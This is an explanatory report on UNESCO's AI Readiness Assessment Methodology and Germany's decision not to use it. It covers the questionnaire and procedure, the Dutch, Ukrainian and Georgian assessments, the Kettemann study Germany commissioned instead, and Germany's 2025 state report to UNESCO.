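# Germany and UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology

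## What a UNESCO readiness assessment is, and Germany's position

Germany has not carried out a readiness assessment, UNESCO's procedure for examining how well prepared a country is to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. The German government told UNESCO this in February 2025 and said it had no interest in carrying one out.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also draws up ethical guidelines for new technologies. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) consists of a long questionnaire and a procedure for answering it. A team from government, universities, business and civil society leads the work in its own country, a consultant or research institute gathers the answers, and UNESCO publishes a country report with a roadmap of reforms. UNESCO (2025) told the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development that more than 70 countries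 were applying the method by November 2025. In Germany, the German Commission for UNESCO, which is based in Bonn and links UNESCO with German politics and civil society, commissioned an academic study instead.

### The Recommendation and its two tools

The RAM supports UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organization's 193 member states adopted by consensus in November 2021. An international group of experts wrote the first draft, governments sent comments in autumn 2020, and their delegates then negotiated the wording for more than a hundred hours. The Recommendation starts from values and principles such as human dignity, transparency and accountability. It then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, ethical governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, environment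 and ecosystems, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

The Recommendation is not a treaty, and states don't have to turn it into national law, but they must report regularly to UNESCO on how they apply it. Germany gave its answer about the RAM in its first report.

The assessment is voluntary. In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO undertook to develop a method for "interested Member States", so a government that declines breaks no commitment. The same paragraph describes readiness as a "dynamic status". A RAM therefore records where a country stands at one moment, and a later one may produce a different result.

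UNESCO's Secretariat drafted the questionnaire, and more than 20 outside experts then revised it in five groups, one for each part. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, while the Czech Republic held the presidency of the European Union. It published the full text as *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023).

A companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, came out on the same day. It examines a single AI system, whereas the RAM examines a whole country. According to the Government of Slovenia in *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024), its main purpose is to check whether algorithms comply with the Recommendation's values and principles, and whether the public can find out about the AI tools in use. For example, a city that wants to buy software for sorting benefit claims could use it to assess that software,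 while the RAM would cover whether the country has any rules for such purchases.

### What the questionnaire covers

The team begins with five general questions, including which ministries are responsible for AI governance and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest of the questionnaire has five dimensions, each with its own indicators. Some indicators are numbers, which the team can usually take from public data sets. Others are open questions about laws and policies, which the team answers in writing, with links to the documents. According to UNESCO, this mix of numbers and open questions is what distinguishes the RAM from other readiness assessments.

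The legal dimension has eight headings, including data protection, public procurement, freedom of information and online safety. Only two of its indicators are numbers: the country's scores on a cybersecurity index and an open data index. The open questions cover more than whether a law exists. On procurement, for instance, the team first states whether the country has a law or policy for buying AI systems. Six follow-up questions cover whether anyone has assessed how well the law or policy works, whether an authority needs special approval before it buys an AI system, and whether there is a list of certified vendors. The remaining three are about the certification: whether it covers ethics or only technical quality, what its scope is, and whether it is mandatory.

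The questionnaire repeats the question about efficacy for almost every law, policy or strategy it covers. Countries with a data protection law answer eleven follow-up questions, including whether people can have their data deleted and whether they can obtain compensation for violations. Those with a national AI strategy answer ten. A government therefore cannot complete a RAM just by listing its statutes. UNESCO also encourages teams to add details beyond the questionnaire if they reveal a strength or a gap.

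In the social and cultural dimension, the numbers include the gap between men and women in internet use and the level of public trust in AI. The open questions include whether there is online content and data for training AI systems in all of the country's official languages. Another is whether the country has a policy on AI's environmental effects and, if so, whether it covers energy, land and water. There is also a question about laws to make the AI workforce more diverse, with a follow-up on whether technology companies must publish diversity statistics.

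The scientific and educational dimension includes general research statistics, such as spending on research and development as a share of gross domestic product. Teams also report more specific figures, such as the number of AI ethics publications per head of population and the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", people who hold the top rank on a data science competition website. They state whether any teaching programmes combine the technical and ethical sides of AI, answering separately for primary schools, secondary schools, universities and vocational training. A German team would have to collect much of this from the 16 Länder, the federal states, which are responsible for schools.

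The economic dimension is the shortest. Its indicators include the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, and whether the country has a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market, including retraining workers whose jobs are automated. The technical and infrastructural dimension covers broadband speed, the number of data centres per head, the quality of official statistics, and whether the country takes part in setting international standards for AI.

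Few countries could answer every question, so UNESCO wants only enough information to cover each category in each dimension. A team may substitute local data where an international data set does not include the country.

### From political backing to a published report

UNESCO sets out the procedure in an annex for its field offices and presents it as an example that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget.

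Work starts when UNESCO and a government agree on an assessment, sometimes at the government's request. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support, so that the people doing the work can deal freely with the relevant agencies. At the same time, it helps set up a National Stakeholder Team to lead the assessment. Ideally this team includes a UNESCO programme specialist, someone from the country's national commission for UNESCO, and an official from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy. Officials from other ministries join them, along with representatives of civil society and business and, if possible, scholars of law, public policy, economics and computer science.

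An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment and compiles the members' contributions. UNESCO headquarters assigns a staff member to help and can add an international expert on AI ethics. Where money is short, one consultant may serve several countries.

A national launch event comes next. Senior politicians show their support, UNESCO trains the team in the method, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to find out what is still missing, which is often data that an agency has not handed over. Under the annex, the team can then go back to the senior officials for help. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group and takes comments. UNESCO introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment at the same meeting so the team can discuss whether to adopt it.

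The final report goes to the country's main stakeholders and is posted on UNESCO's public online observatory. The report's roadmap sets out which institutions the country needs to build or strengthen to apply the Recommendation. A government can later ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment and measure progress against that roadmap.

UNESCO stresses that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other". The questionnaire has no formula for an overall score, though UNESCO allows comparisons between countries on specific topics so they can learn from one another.

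### Which European countries have done one

Much of the work so far has taken place outside Europe, funded by donors. According to UNESCO, the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has paid or is paying for RAMs in 15 countries, and the Japanese government for RAMs in 24. The European Commission's department for international partnerships supports pilots of the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment in 18 countries. UNESCO highlights findings from Chile, Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. Kenya's assessment showed that 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Germany would learn little from the equivalent figures for itself. The RAM of a rich neighbour under the same EU law is a better guide to what Germany has forgone.

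The Netherlands published its report in May 2025, becoming the first European country to complete one. TNO Vector, part of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, carried out the assessment for the ministry of education, culture and science and the ministry of the interior, and describes the work in *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). Its researchers collected and analysed data on about a hundred indicators across the five dimensions, and drew on earlier research into digital policy by TNO and others.

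For the recommendations, TNO Vector consulted a group of outside experts in two workshops in 2024. It names twelve participating bodies but does not say how many people attended. The bodies were UNESCO, TNO itself, three ministries, four universities, the employers' federation VNO-NCW, a national AI coalition and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Academia and government were well represented, civil society less so, and no trade union is listed.

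The Dutch report credits the Netherlands with a leading role because of its robust legislation and transparency, and singles out the central register of algorithms used by public authorities as a support for public trust. The country also scores above average on the UN's e-government indexes and in rankings of cybersecurity and investment in AI research. TNO Vector's summary gives little detail on what should change, saying only that the recommendations stress "the need for continuous attention to AI governance". TNO Vector did the assessment for two ministries, so its praise for Dutch policy deserves some caution. Still, the Dutch case shows that a wealthy EU member can use the method without a donor. It also shows that other governments are interested in the result, since several had already approached TNO Vector through UNESCO to learn how it did the assessment.

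Ukraine and Georgia followed in a joint project funded by the European Commission. UNESCO hired the consultancy PMCG for both, on a contract from September 2025 to February 2026, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine*. Neither country had a national AI strategy, and each assessment was meant to prepare for one. Germany has had a strategy since 2018, so it would have needed a RAM to test an existing policy.

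The Ukrainian assessment followed the annex closely. At the launch in Kyiv on 12 November 2025, a deputy minister spoke for the government, and the organisers set up a steering committee from ministries, regulators, universities, civil society, business and international organisations. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* lists three planned reports: a diagnosis, a synthesis and a country report with policy advice. Consultation workshops followed in Lviv and Kyiv in January 2026, and PMCG presented the findings in Kyiv on 16 April. PMCG's *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine* lists the country's strengths as its digital administration, IT industry, high connectivity and growing pool of AI talent. The gaps are more specific than any in the Dutch summary. Ukraine lacks a comprehensive regulatory framework, its institutions coordinate poorly, and it needs more investment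 in innovation and wider AI skills in the workforce. The full report was planned for June 2026, according to the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine's *Etika shtuchnogo intelektu ta ochikuvani zmini dlya Ukrani u 2026 roci*.

In Georgia, PMCG held consultation workshops in Batumi, Kutaisi and Telavi as well as in the capital, Tbilisi. The Georgian report is on UNESCO's website, and PMCG discussed it with officials, companies and universities at a forum in Tbilisi on 17 April 2026.

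Other European countries besides these three are involved. According to its government, Slovenia was one of about 50 states applying the RAM in February 2024. PMCG's *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia* notes that the EU also funds similar assessments in its member states. Montenegro should not be counted among the countries applying the RAM. The report in UNDP's *Montenegro presents its first AI Readiness Assessment Report for the Public Administration* (2025) has a similar name, but it uses a UN Development Programme method and covers only the public administration.

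### Weaknesses of the method

The RAM depends on the goodwill of the government under assessment. Political backing comes first in the procedure because the team needs data that only ministries hold. But officials from those ministries also sit on the team, and in the Netherlands two of them commissioned the study. UNESCO's safeguards are the independent consultant, the mixed membership of the team and the publication of the report. UNESCO also points to a peer review of the reports at its Global Forum in 2025. None of these measures obliges a government to accept an unwelcome finding or act on the roadmap.

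The question about efficacy is also weaker than it looks, because a team only has to say whether anyone has assessed a law and link the assessment. UNESCO's guidance encourages teams to judge whether the assessment was any good and whether the law works. A careful team will do so, but a hurried one can just answer "yes".

Many of the numerical indicators measure capacity more than ethics. A country could have fast broadband and many AI patents and Kaggle grandmasters, yet give people no remedy when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a benefit. Other indicators, such as access to electricity or 3G mobile coverage, hardly distinguish one rich country from another. UNESCO replies that it uses existing figures to combine them with other evidence. That is reasonable, but it leaves much to the report writer's judgement.

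The indicator for company spending on AI services mistakenly gives industry code 62 two meanings. A footnote defines it as security and commodity brokers, its meaning in an older American classification. A few lines later, code 62.0 refers to computer programming and consultancy, as it does in the British classification. Two consultants following the instructions could therefore collect figures for different industries.

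The questionnaire also dates from 2022, and none of its indicators deals with generative AI, which produces text and images. The introduction to the technical dimension includes supercomputers in its scope, but the indicators record the number of data centres and the distance to the nearest one, not their computing power. UNESCO has begun to revise the method. The latest McGovern grant pays for work on this, as well as assessments in six more countries and a synthesis of the completed ones.

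## The study Germany commissioned instead, 2021 to 2022

At the end of 2021, just after UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, the German Commission for UNESCO commissioned a study of the conditions for applying it in Germany. The study, Matthias Kettemann's *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), is a legal and policy analysis of about 50 pages. Kettemann was a professor at the University of Innsbruck's institute for legal theory and led a research programme at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research.

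The German Commission ordered the study in 2021, a year before UNESCO launched the RAM in December 2022, and had the result months before the launch. Germany's 2025 state report describes the study as done "instead of implementing a RAM", but that wording fits the later period, when the RAM existed and Germany still did not use it. The German Commission knew about the RAM by 2023, when it published a brochure with its Dutch and Slovenian counterparts. In the brochure, UNESCO presented the RAM as a means of applying the Recommendation and reported that it was piloting its tools.

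### Scope and sources

Kettemann worked with six research assistants and junior researchers. They covered five of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, and gender. For each area they asked what laws, bodies and programmes Germany and the EU already had, where action was most needed, and whether anyone had already pointed this out. Each chapter also has a brief comparison with countries in Africa or Asia.

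The team worked almost entirely from documents. The main ones were the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, the German AI strategy of 2018 with its 2020 update, and the guidelines of an EU expert group. The team also relied on two German advisory reports, one from the Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government had set up, and the other from a Bundestag study commission on AI, made up of members of parliament and outside experts.

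The team worked fast, last checking its online sources on 10 December 2021, 17 days after the Recommendation's adoption. The study mostly cites the June 2021 draft of the Recommendation and contains some hasty errors. It sometimes calls the draft AI Act a directive, which member states would have to turn into national law, although it was a regulation and would apply directly. It also cites the same rule on testing once as part of Article 9 and once as Article 6.

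### How the Recommendation compares with other texts

Before turning to Germany, Kettemann asked what the Recommendation added to three other international projects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted its AI principles in May 2019. He found them concise but written from an economic point of view, since they urge governments to move AI quickly from research into use and to adapt their rules to favour innovation. He argued that the OECD principles contain values almost anyone could agree with, such as fairness and transparency, but leave open what governments should do about them. The Recommendation, by contrast, sets out tasks for each policy area.

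The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was preparing its own AI rules. Its expert committee on AI had concluded in December 2020 that no binding international instrument dealt specifically with AI and that existing human rights protection had gaps. The committee recommended a binding instrument to fill them. Kettemann valued this work but noted that the experts had not needed to find consensus among governments. UNESCO's text had to be acceptable to all its member states, including China.

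The draft AI Act was the only one of these texts that would bind companies and authorities directly. It sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, banned certain practices and imposed duties on providers and users of high-risk systems. Kettemann welcomed its plan for an EU database of high-risk systems. His main criticisms were that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to complain or seek redress, and that the enforcement system was partly incoherent.

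Kettemann concluded that the Recommendation stood out for its global reach, its open drafting process and its attention to "blind spots" such as gender, the environment, education and poorer countries. This is a fair description, but breadth is easier to achieve in a text that no court can enforce. Kettemann partly concedes this, writing that a binding global law could not have had such strong language on human rights. He was also writing for an organisation that promotes the Recommendation, though he did find that its demands on gender at first remain superficial.

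### What Germany had and what it lacked

The chapter on ethical impact assessment is the most detailed. Kettemann went through paragraphs 50 to 53 of the Recommendation and searched German and EU documents for a counterpart to each demand. He judged that these documents had largely met the basic demand for a framework to assess the effects of AI, and that Germany only had to put it into practice everywhere. This judgment was generous, because his evidence was a draft law and proposals from advisory bodies. He was harsher in the chapter's conclusion, where he wrote that Germany had a lot of catching up to do and still lacked a clear legal framework, partly because it had been waiting for the EU.

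Kettemann found that under the draft AI Act, authorities could demand a system's logs, but affected people and organisations could not. Neither the draft nor the German strategy required anyone to publish an ethical impact assessment or to study how AI affects poverty. The draft also did not necessarily require tests under real conditions. Kettemann proposed that Germany go further than the EU and demand more transparency from providers. He also proposed requiring public authorities to monitor the AI they use, and suggested that the Bundestag's technology assessment office could take on ethical assessments of algorithms.

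On governance, Germany had its AI strategy and some rules for particular sectors. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the Länder, requires labels on social bots and some transparency about the algorithms that recommend content. Germany had no general framework for accountable AI, and self-assessment by public authorities was still being planned. It also had a roadmap for technical standards, but Kettemann found it too narrowly technical, with little provision for hearing the people an AI system affects. He proposed testing ways to give them a say. One model was the co-determination that German employees have at work, which the Bundestag's study commission wanted to adapt to AI and Kettemann wanted to test in other fields.

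On data policy, he found that the government had helped set up the data infrastructure project GAIA-X, opened a portal for public data, begun regular talks with data protection authorities and announced funding for AI service centres. He saw a need to coordinate data protection law better with the AI strategies, bring researchers and practitioners together, and encourage companies to share data. This chapter is the weakest of the five because it mostly lists initiatives without judging whether any of them worked. According to a footnote, the Länder have their own AI strategies with sections on data, but the team chose not to describe them.

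Germany also cooperated internationally through the G7, the G20, the OECD and FAIR Forward, a German development programme for AI in Africa and Asia. Kettemann criticised the government for thinking mainly in European terms and hardly mentioning private companies as partners in development work. He called for more joint research with the least developed countries, and for their researchers to take a leading part in it.

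Kettemann judged Germany most harshly on gender. The word appears once in the 2018 AI strategy, in a passage on the risks of AI at work. Neither the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency nor the ministry responsible for gender equality actively helped carry out the strategy from the start, though the ministry had recently begun coordinating three projects on equality in the labour market. Women made up 16% of AI specialists in Germany, compared with 22% worldwide, and earned on average 25% less than men in the sector. Kettemann wanted more support for women entering the field, more visible role models and strong incentives for companies to change how they work. He wrote that Germany was only at the very beginning of keeping stereotypes out of AI systems.

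### The eight action points

Kettemann condensed all this into eight action points for politicians and officials. The most concrete one calls on the German legislature to write clearer rules for ethical impact assessments and for monitoring AI, including a right for users to obtain transparency records. Internal checks would not be enough without public oversight. Companies would also have to make sure that people can understand the results of AI decisions and that someone can justify them.

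Another recommendation is that the federal government guarantee researchers access to AI research data, with privacy safeguards, so that large companies cannot monopolise it. Selected civil society groups should have the same access, because they can act as public watchdogs and their interests differ from those of academics.

Kettemann recommended that the government, companies and standards bodies give civil society a stronger voice in setting technical standards. Industry has traditionally dominated this work, and under the draft AI Act these standards would determine much of what the law meant in practice. He wanted data protection authorities, consumer groups and representatives of vulnerable people to take part. He also called for more diverse development teams and a duty to document training data, to help keep it free of stereotypes.

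The other four points are closer to statements of principle. AI should respect human rights, stay within ethical limits throughout its life cycle, become accessible worldwide and contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None of the eight points names a ministry, a deadline or a budget. The Bundestag has on file a five-page short version, the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz*, which contains the points but not the analysis showing which German rules fell short.

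### How the study differs from a RAM

A RAM relies on consultation, but Kettemann mentions no interviews, surveys or workshops. His team could compare the commitments in the documents with the Recommendation's requirements, but it had little way to find out how ministries used AI. For example, the team did not ask any authorities before writing that they had no established practice of self-assessment.

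The study also leaves out six policy areas: the environment, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health. These are odd omissions for a UNESCO project. Kettemann describes culture, education and science as core parts of UNESCO's mandate and praises the Recommendation for its attention to the environment and education, but he gives no chapter to Germany's record on any of them. Of the RAM's five dimensions, the study covers much of the legal one and part of the social one. It does not systematically examine schools, the labour market or technical infrastructure. Because it leaves out education, it also misses much of the work of the Länder.

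The study also has no set of numerical indicators. Its only statistics on Germany are about women in AI and come from a 2018 infographic by the data company Statista. Without a baseline, nobody can repeat the study in a few years and measure the change. Kettemann wrote that the test of the Recommendation's success would be the laws, programmes and funding that followed, but the study contains no roadmap and assigns nobody to check whether they follow.

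The study does have advantages over a RAM. Kettemann compared the content of the rules with the Recommendation's requirements instead of filling in a questionnaire about laws, and so noticed that the draft AI Act gave only authorities access to a system's logs. He also recorded which gaps German advisory bodies had already identified, so that a ministry could see where it was ignoring its own experts. He delivered the study while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and Germany could still have pressed for changes, whereas the Dutch RAM report appeared only after the law was in force.

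### Reception in the Bundestag and the government

Kettemann and three representatives of the German Commission presented the Recommendation to the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs on 28 September 2022. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022) shows that this committee was the host, while the 2025 state report wrongly names the education and research committee.

Kettemann went further there than in the study. He called for a public register, in language ordinary citizens can understand, of the AI systems that authorities use or plan to use. He wanted it to cover every use that affects civil rights beyond a certain degree. He also suggested that Germany support a duty to explain AI decisions that seriously affect people.

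Members of all the parties that spoke were interested, but some were critical. Armand Zorn of the Social Democrats asked where the draft AI Act needed improvement. Kettemann named gender diversity, environmental effects and the consequences for poorer countries, but ruled out major changes to the draft for political reasons. When Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP asked about innovation, Kettemann agreed that the draft defined AI too broadly and would burden medium-sized firms whose products contain only a few algorithms.

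Joana Cotar of the right-wing AfD asked whether it was overreach to demand more diverse development teams. She also asked why the share of women was only 16% despite all the programmes to attract them. Lutz Möller of the German Commission replied that the Recommendation is addressed to states and not directly to companies. His reply did not explain the figure, and a study based on documents could not explain it either. The committee took note of the presentation, and the minutes record no further decision.

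A month later the AfD returned to the subject in *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Lenk, Cotar and colleagues, 2022), which cited the study and put ten questions to the federal government. Among other things, the AfD asked whether Germany should create a transparency register, what it had done about impact assessments and how it would promote gender equality in AI.

The government's reply, *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung 2022), is the clearest evidence of what happened to the proposals. The government said that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI convention already dealt with the central questions. It would monitor whether the Recommendation required anything more, taking the study into account. It gave this same answer to seven of the ten questions, including those on the register, impact assessments and gender. It neither rejected nor adopted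 any of Kettemann's proposals.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, which resembles what Kettemann had proposed to the committee. But 27 governments and the European Parliament negotiated that law, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the study influenced it. The German Commission made more use of the study's themes, and later held workshops on gender and on cooperation with Africa. The 2025 state report lists the study among publications meant to raise awareness of the Recommendation.

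## Germany's 2025 report to UNESCO

Germany submitted its first official report on the Recommendation in February 2025. The 18-page document consists of answers to 44 questions from UNESCO. Experts contributed to the answers, and the federal government and the Länder agreed on them. The German Commission for UNESCO coordinated the work and edited the published version.

The German Commission did not name the experts, so readers cannot tell whether any critic of government policy saw the answers in the AI report before they went to UNESCO. Germany was more open about its report to UNESCO on science and researchers, *Zweiter deutscher Staatenbericht (2025) zur UNESCO-Empfehlung von 2017* (2025). The federal government and the Länder invited contributions to that report from the ten members of the Alliance of Science Organisations and from two research funders, the Stifterverband and the Volkswagen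 Foundation.

### The answers on the RAM

Four of the questions deal with UNESCO's assessment tools. In question 1.6, UNESCO asked whether Germany had worked with it on the RAM or the Ethical Impact Assessment. Germany answered "Neither." It answered "Not applicable" to questions 1.7 and 1.8, which were about the issues a RAM had revealed and the country's plans for acting on its recommendations. In question 1.9, UNESCO asked countries that had not used the tools whether they were interested in doing so with its Secretariat. Germany answered "No."

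Germany gave no reason for its refusal, and UNESCO did not ask for one. Germany said that the German Commission had ordered Kettemann's study instead, but did not explain why. Asked about outside influences on the Recommendation, Germany wrote that new technical trends and regulatory initiatives were constantly emerging, but it did not connect this with the RAM. The refusal applies only to an exercise with UNESCO's Secretariat, so a German ministry or university could still work through the questionnaire alone. Germany did not mention any plan to do that.

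UNESCO also asked whether Germany planned to apply the Recommendation through a national AI ethics commission or by other means. Germany has no such central commission. It listed several other bodies, including the German Ethics Council, which published an opinion on AI in 2023, and ethics committees at universities and research institutes. It did not name any body responsible for checking how the government applies the Recommendation.

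### A shortened RAM questionnaire

The first ten questions are about promoting the Recommendation. The other 34 follow the RAM's five dimensions, in the same order and sometimes in almost the same words. The part on the "policy environment" corresponds to the RAM's legal dimension and also includes some of the RAM's general opening questions.

Germany therefore answered part of a RAM questionnaire, although it declined the RAM itself. But UNESCO left out most of the follow-up questions, including the recurring question about efficacy. On data protection, Germany only had to name its laws. Its whole answer on public procurement of AI systems is that the general procurement rules apply and that systems must comply with the AI Act and other regulations.

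Of these 34 questions, 21 call for a yes or no. Germany began 19 answers with "yes" and one with "no", and its answer to the remaining question, on technical standards, amounts to a yes. Some of the yeses are only weakly supported by the explanations that follow them. UNESCO asked whether Germany had enacted a law or policy to make the AI workforce more diverse. Germany said yes, but explained that its AI strategy focuses on training and recruitment and that it has no separate strategy for diversity. It also said yes to having a comprehensive framework for managing and publishing data, but described a data institute that it still intended to set up.

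### Laws, languages and public trust

Several of the legal answers are based on the AI Act, including those on telling people about automated decisions and on redress for harm. Germany also listed national laws, some of them much older. The Stock Exchange Act has contained terms such as "computer algorithm" since 2007, and the Works Constitution Act mentions AI in its rules on protecting employees. The Road Traffic Act regulates self-driving vehicles without using the word "AI".

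Germany named eleven federal ministries as responsible for AI, with the economic affairs and justice ministries in charge of regulation. UNESCO had also asked about the composition of the teams, but Germany did not describe them or explain how the ministries settle disagreements.

Germany acknowledged that it has no common framework for addressing the gap between men and women in digital skills and careers, and described individual programmes. More than 135,000 girls took part in the previous year's Girls' Day, which introduces them to careers with few women, and the research ministry was funding 29 junior AI research groups led by women. Germany did not give the share of women among its AI specialists, so the report does not show whether the programmes have raised the low share that Kettemann criticised.

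Germany reported that there is enough data to train AI systems in German, but not in the languages that have official status only in some Länder, such as Frisian in Schleswig-Holstein and Sorbian in Saxony. It added that other languages and dialects have the same problem.

To show how it measures public trust in AI, Germany cited a survey of people aged 12 to 99. In 2023, 48% of respondents were confident that they could recognise the risks of AI systems themselves, up from 27% in 2021. This measures people's trust in their own judgement, and those who feel able to spot the risks of AI may trust it less.

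On the environment, Germany cited the AI Act and 53 projects that had received about €72.4 million over five years. The projects use AI for purposes such as protecting species and managing water. They do not show whether Germany has a policy on the energy, land and water that AI itself consumes, which a RAM team would have to find out.

### Research, schools and companies

Researchers in Germany published about 31,000 articles on AI in 2023, the fifth-highest number after China, the United States, India and the United Kingdom. UNESCO had suggested figures per head, and Germany's figure of about 367 articles per million inhabitants would rank it well ahead of China and India. Germany did not report how many of the articles were about ethics.

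The federal government had no total for AI researchers, because the Länder and the large research organisations fund most of them. The six AI centres of excellence that it funds jointly with the Länder employ more than 2,000 researchers.

The limits of a report from a federal state are even clearer in education, because the federal government does not monitor curricula in detail. According to the report, all 16 Länder have compulsory digital literacy courses that regularly teach AI skills, and their education ministers published joint recommendations on AI in schools in October 2024. For universities, the government used figures from the OECD review, which found 50 full degree programmes in AI in December 2022. It gave no figures for schools or vocational training, so the report does not show how many pupils learn anything about the ethics of AI.

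UNESCO also asked how many AI companies Germany has. Germany replied that the term is hard to define and instead gave the share of companies that use AI. According to the Federal Statistical Office, this rose from 12% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, when the EU average was 13.5%. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, put it at 27% in June 2024, up from 13.3% a year earlier. The two sources roughly agreed in 2023 but differed by seven percentage points in 2024. Germany did not explain the gap, which could be due to different samples or questions. In both sources, use was growing so fast that the figures would soon have been out of date.

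AI use varied more between industries than between the surveys. In information and communication, 61% of companies used AI, compared with 10% in construction. UNESCO had asked about the public sector in the same question, but Germany gave percentages for nine branches of business and none for public authorities. This is the most serious omission in the report, because much of the Recommendation concerns how states use AI on their own citizens.

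### Data centres per person

Germany reported that it had no policy for AI-driven cloud computing and was not adopting one. This answer, in the technical part, is the report's only "no" to a question about policy. Most of the other technical answers are numbers, which can mean little, as the number of data centres per person shows.

The government wrote that it had no scientifically valid information on how many data centres Germany has. It therefore used estimates from two industry associations, Bitkom and the German Data Centre Association, and divided each by a population of 84.48 million.

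| Estimate | Year | Data centres | Minimum size | Centres per person | People per centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 2022 | about 3,000 | 40 kW for the whole centre | 0.0000355 | 28,160 |
| German Data Centre Association | 2024 | about 2,000 | 50 kW for IT alone | 0.0000237 | 42,240 |

The second result is a third lower, but the associations count different things, so the difference does not show that Germany lost 1,000 data centres in two years. Bitkom includes every centre with a total power above 40 kilowatts, which covers cooling and lighting as well as computers. The German Data Centre Association counts only the power for the computers and uses a threshold of 50 kilowatts. Bitkom would therefore include a centre that uses 40 kilowatts for its computers and 20 for everything else, but the German Data Centre Association would not. Both totals are also rounded estimates.

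Even an exact count would be a poor measure of a country's capacity for AI, because centres of every size count the same. A country with 2,000 centres of 50 kilowatts each would score 200 times higher than a country of equal population with ten centres of 100 megawatts each, despite having only a tenth of the computing power, measured by electricity. The indicator also does not measure whether the centres have chips suited to AI or whether researchers and small companies can afford to use them.

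UNESCO asked what share of the population had at least 3G mobile coverage, and Germany answered 85% for 2023. That cannot be right, since 5G coverage alone was 98.1% that year. Germany's answer links to a Statista overview of mobile internet, so the 85% is probably the share of people who use mobile internet rather than the share who could get a signal.

Other sources in the report are weak too. The figure for access to electricity, 100%, comes from a Wikipedia list. The link to Bavaria's policy on AI in schools leads to a file on a staff member's computer, which readers can't open. An outside reviewer would probably have caught these small mistakes.

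### The German Commission's events

Much of the report's first part lists events. The German Commission held its first, an online discussion of where Germany stood, on 1 December 2021, a week after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. About 100 people from politics, universities and civil society took part. In May 2022, about 40 experts discussed how politicians and officials could use AI to promote gender equality. In November 2022, about 30 met in Bonn to discuss what German research and development policy could contribute to ethical AI in Africa.

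The largest event, "Ethical AI in Europe", brought together about 140 experts online in June 2023. The German Commission organised it with its counterparts in Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg to discuss how the Recommendation, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention fit together. Three workshops on culture followed between October 2023 and May 2024, with 80 to 120 experts at each. They covered the risks of AI in the arts, its effects on work in the cultural sector and the diversity of cultural expression. The workshops were a useful addition because Kettemann had left culture out of his study. The German Commission published a policy paper on the subject in 2024.

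None of these events was a RAM workshop. The workshops on gender and Africa took place before UNESCO launched the RAM. The later events could have been part of a RAM, but Germany had no National Stakeholder Team to hold them. The German experts discussed one subject at a time and had no draft report on Germany to review.

The German Commission also hosted an online seminar with the Korean and Slovenian commissions in February 2024. More than 80 representatives from around the world described how their countries were applying the Recommendation, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Germany cited this seminar when UNESCO asked whether it had taken part in UNESCO's own events, such as the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. That hardly answers the question, because the three national commissions organised the seminar themselves.

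### The Responsible AI Assessments

Germany has turned the Recommendation into a working assessment method, though for use in other countries. FAIR Forward, the development ministry's AI programme, works with Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. It developed the Responsible AI Assessments with experts from sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The assessments help people find and reduce the risks of an AI project.

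The method covers the whole life of a system, from initial design and data collection to model training and use. One guide explains the procedure step by step. Another contains questions for each stage about bias, fairness and the effects on different groups. A third covers ways to measure problems in the data and the model, as IRCAI's *Responsible AI Assessments* (2025) explains. IRCAI is an AI research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices.

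FAIR Forward tested the method on seven AI projects in six of its partner countries. The projects included a landslide detection system in Rwanda, a system for detecting disease in cashew trees in Ghana, and a chatbot in Kenya. The guides are free for anyone to use and adapt. In 2024, the programme also trained African mentors who advise other AI projects.

The method is much closer to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment than to the RAM. A team could use it to find out whether the cashew system works badly on small farms, but not whether Ghana has adequate laws on AI. It also provides no information about Germany, which did not report using it on its own authorities' AI systems. A German job centre or tax office could still put the same questions to its software supplier.

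### Self-reporting and independent assessment

A self-report has advantages. It is inexpensive, and it records a position that the federal government and all 16 Länder accept. The 2025 report also covers education, the environment and the economy, which Kettemann did not examine. Because the answers are official, members of parliament and journalists can hold the government to them.

The weakness is that the people who answered were mostly responsible for the policies themselves, and nobody outside government had the job of challenging them. An independent consultant would have noticed that the figures on AI use left out the public sector and could have asked the ministries for the missing data. If the ministries had refused, the consultant could have recorded the refusal as a finding.

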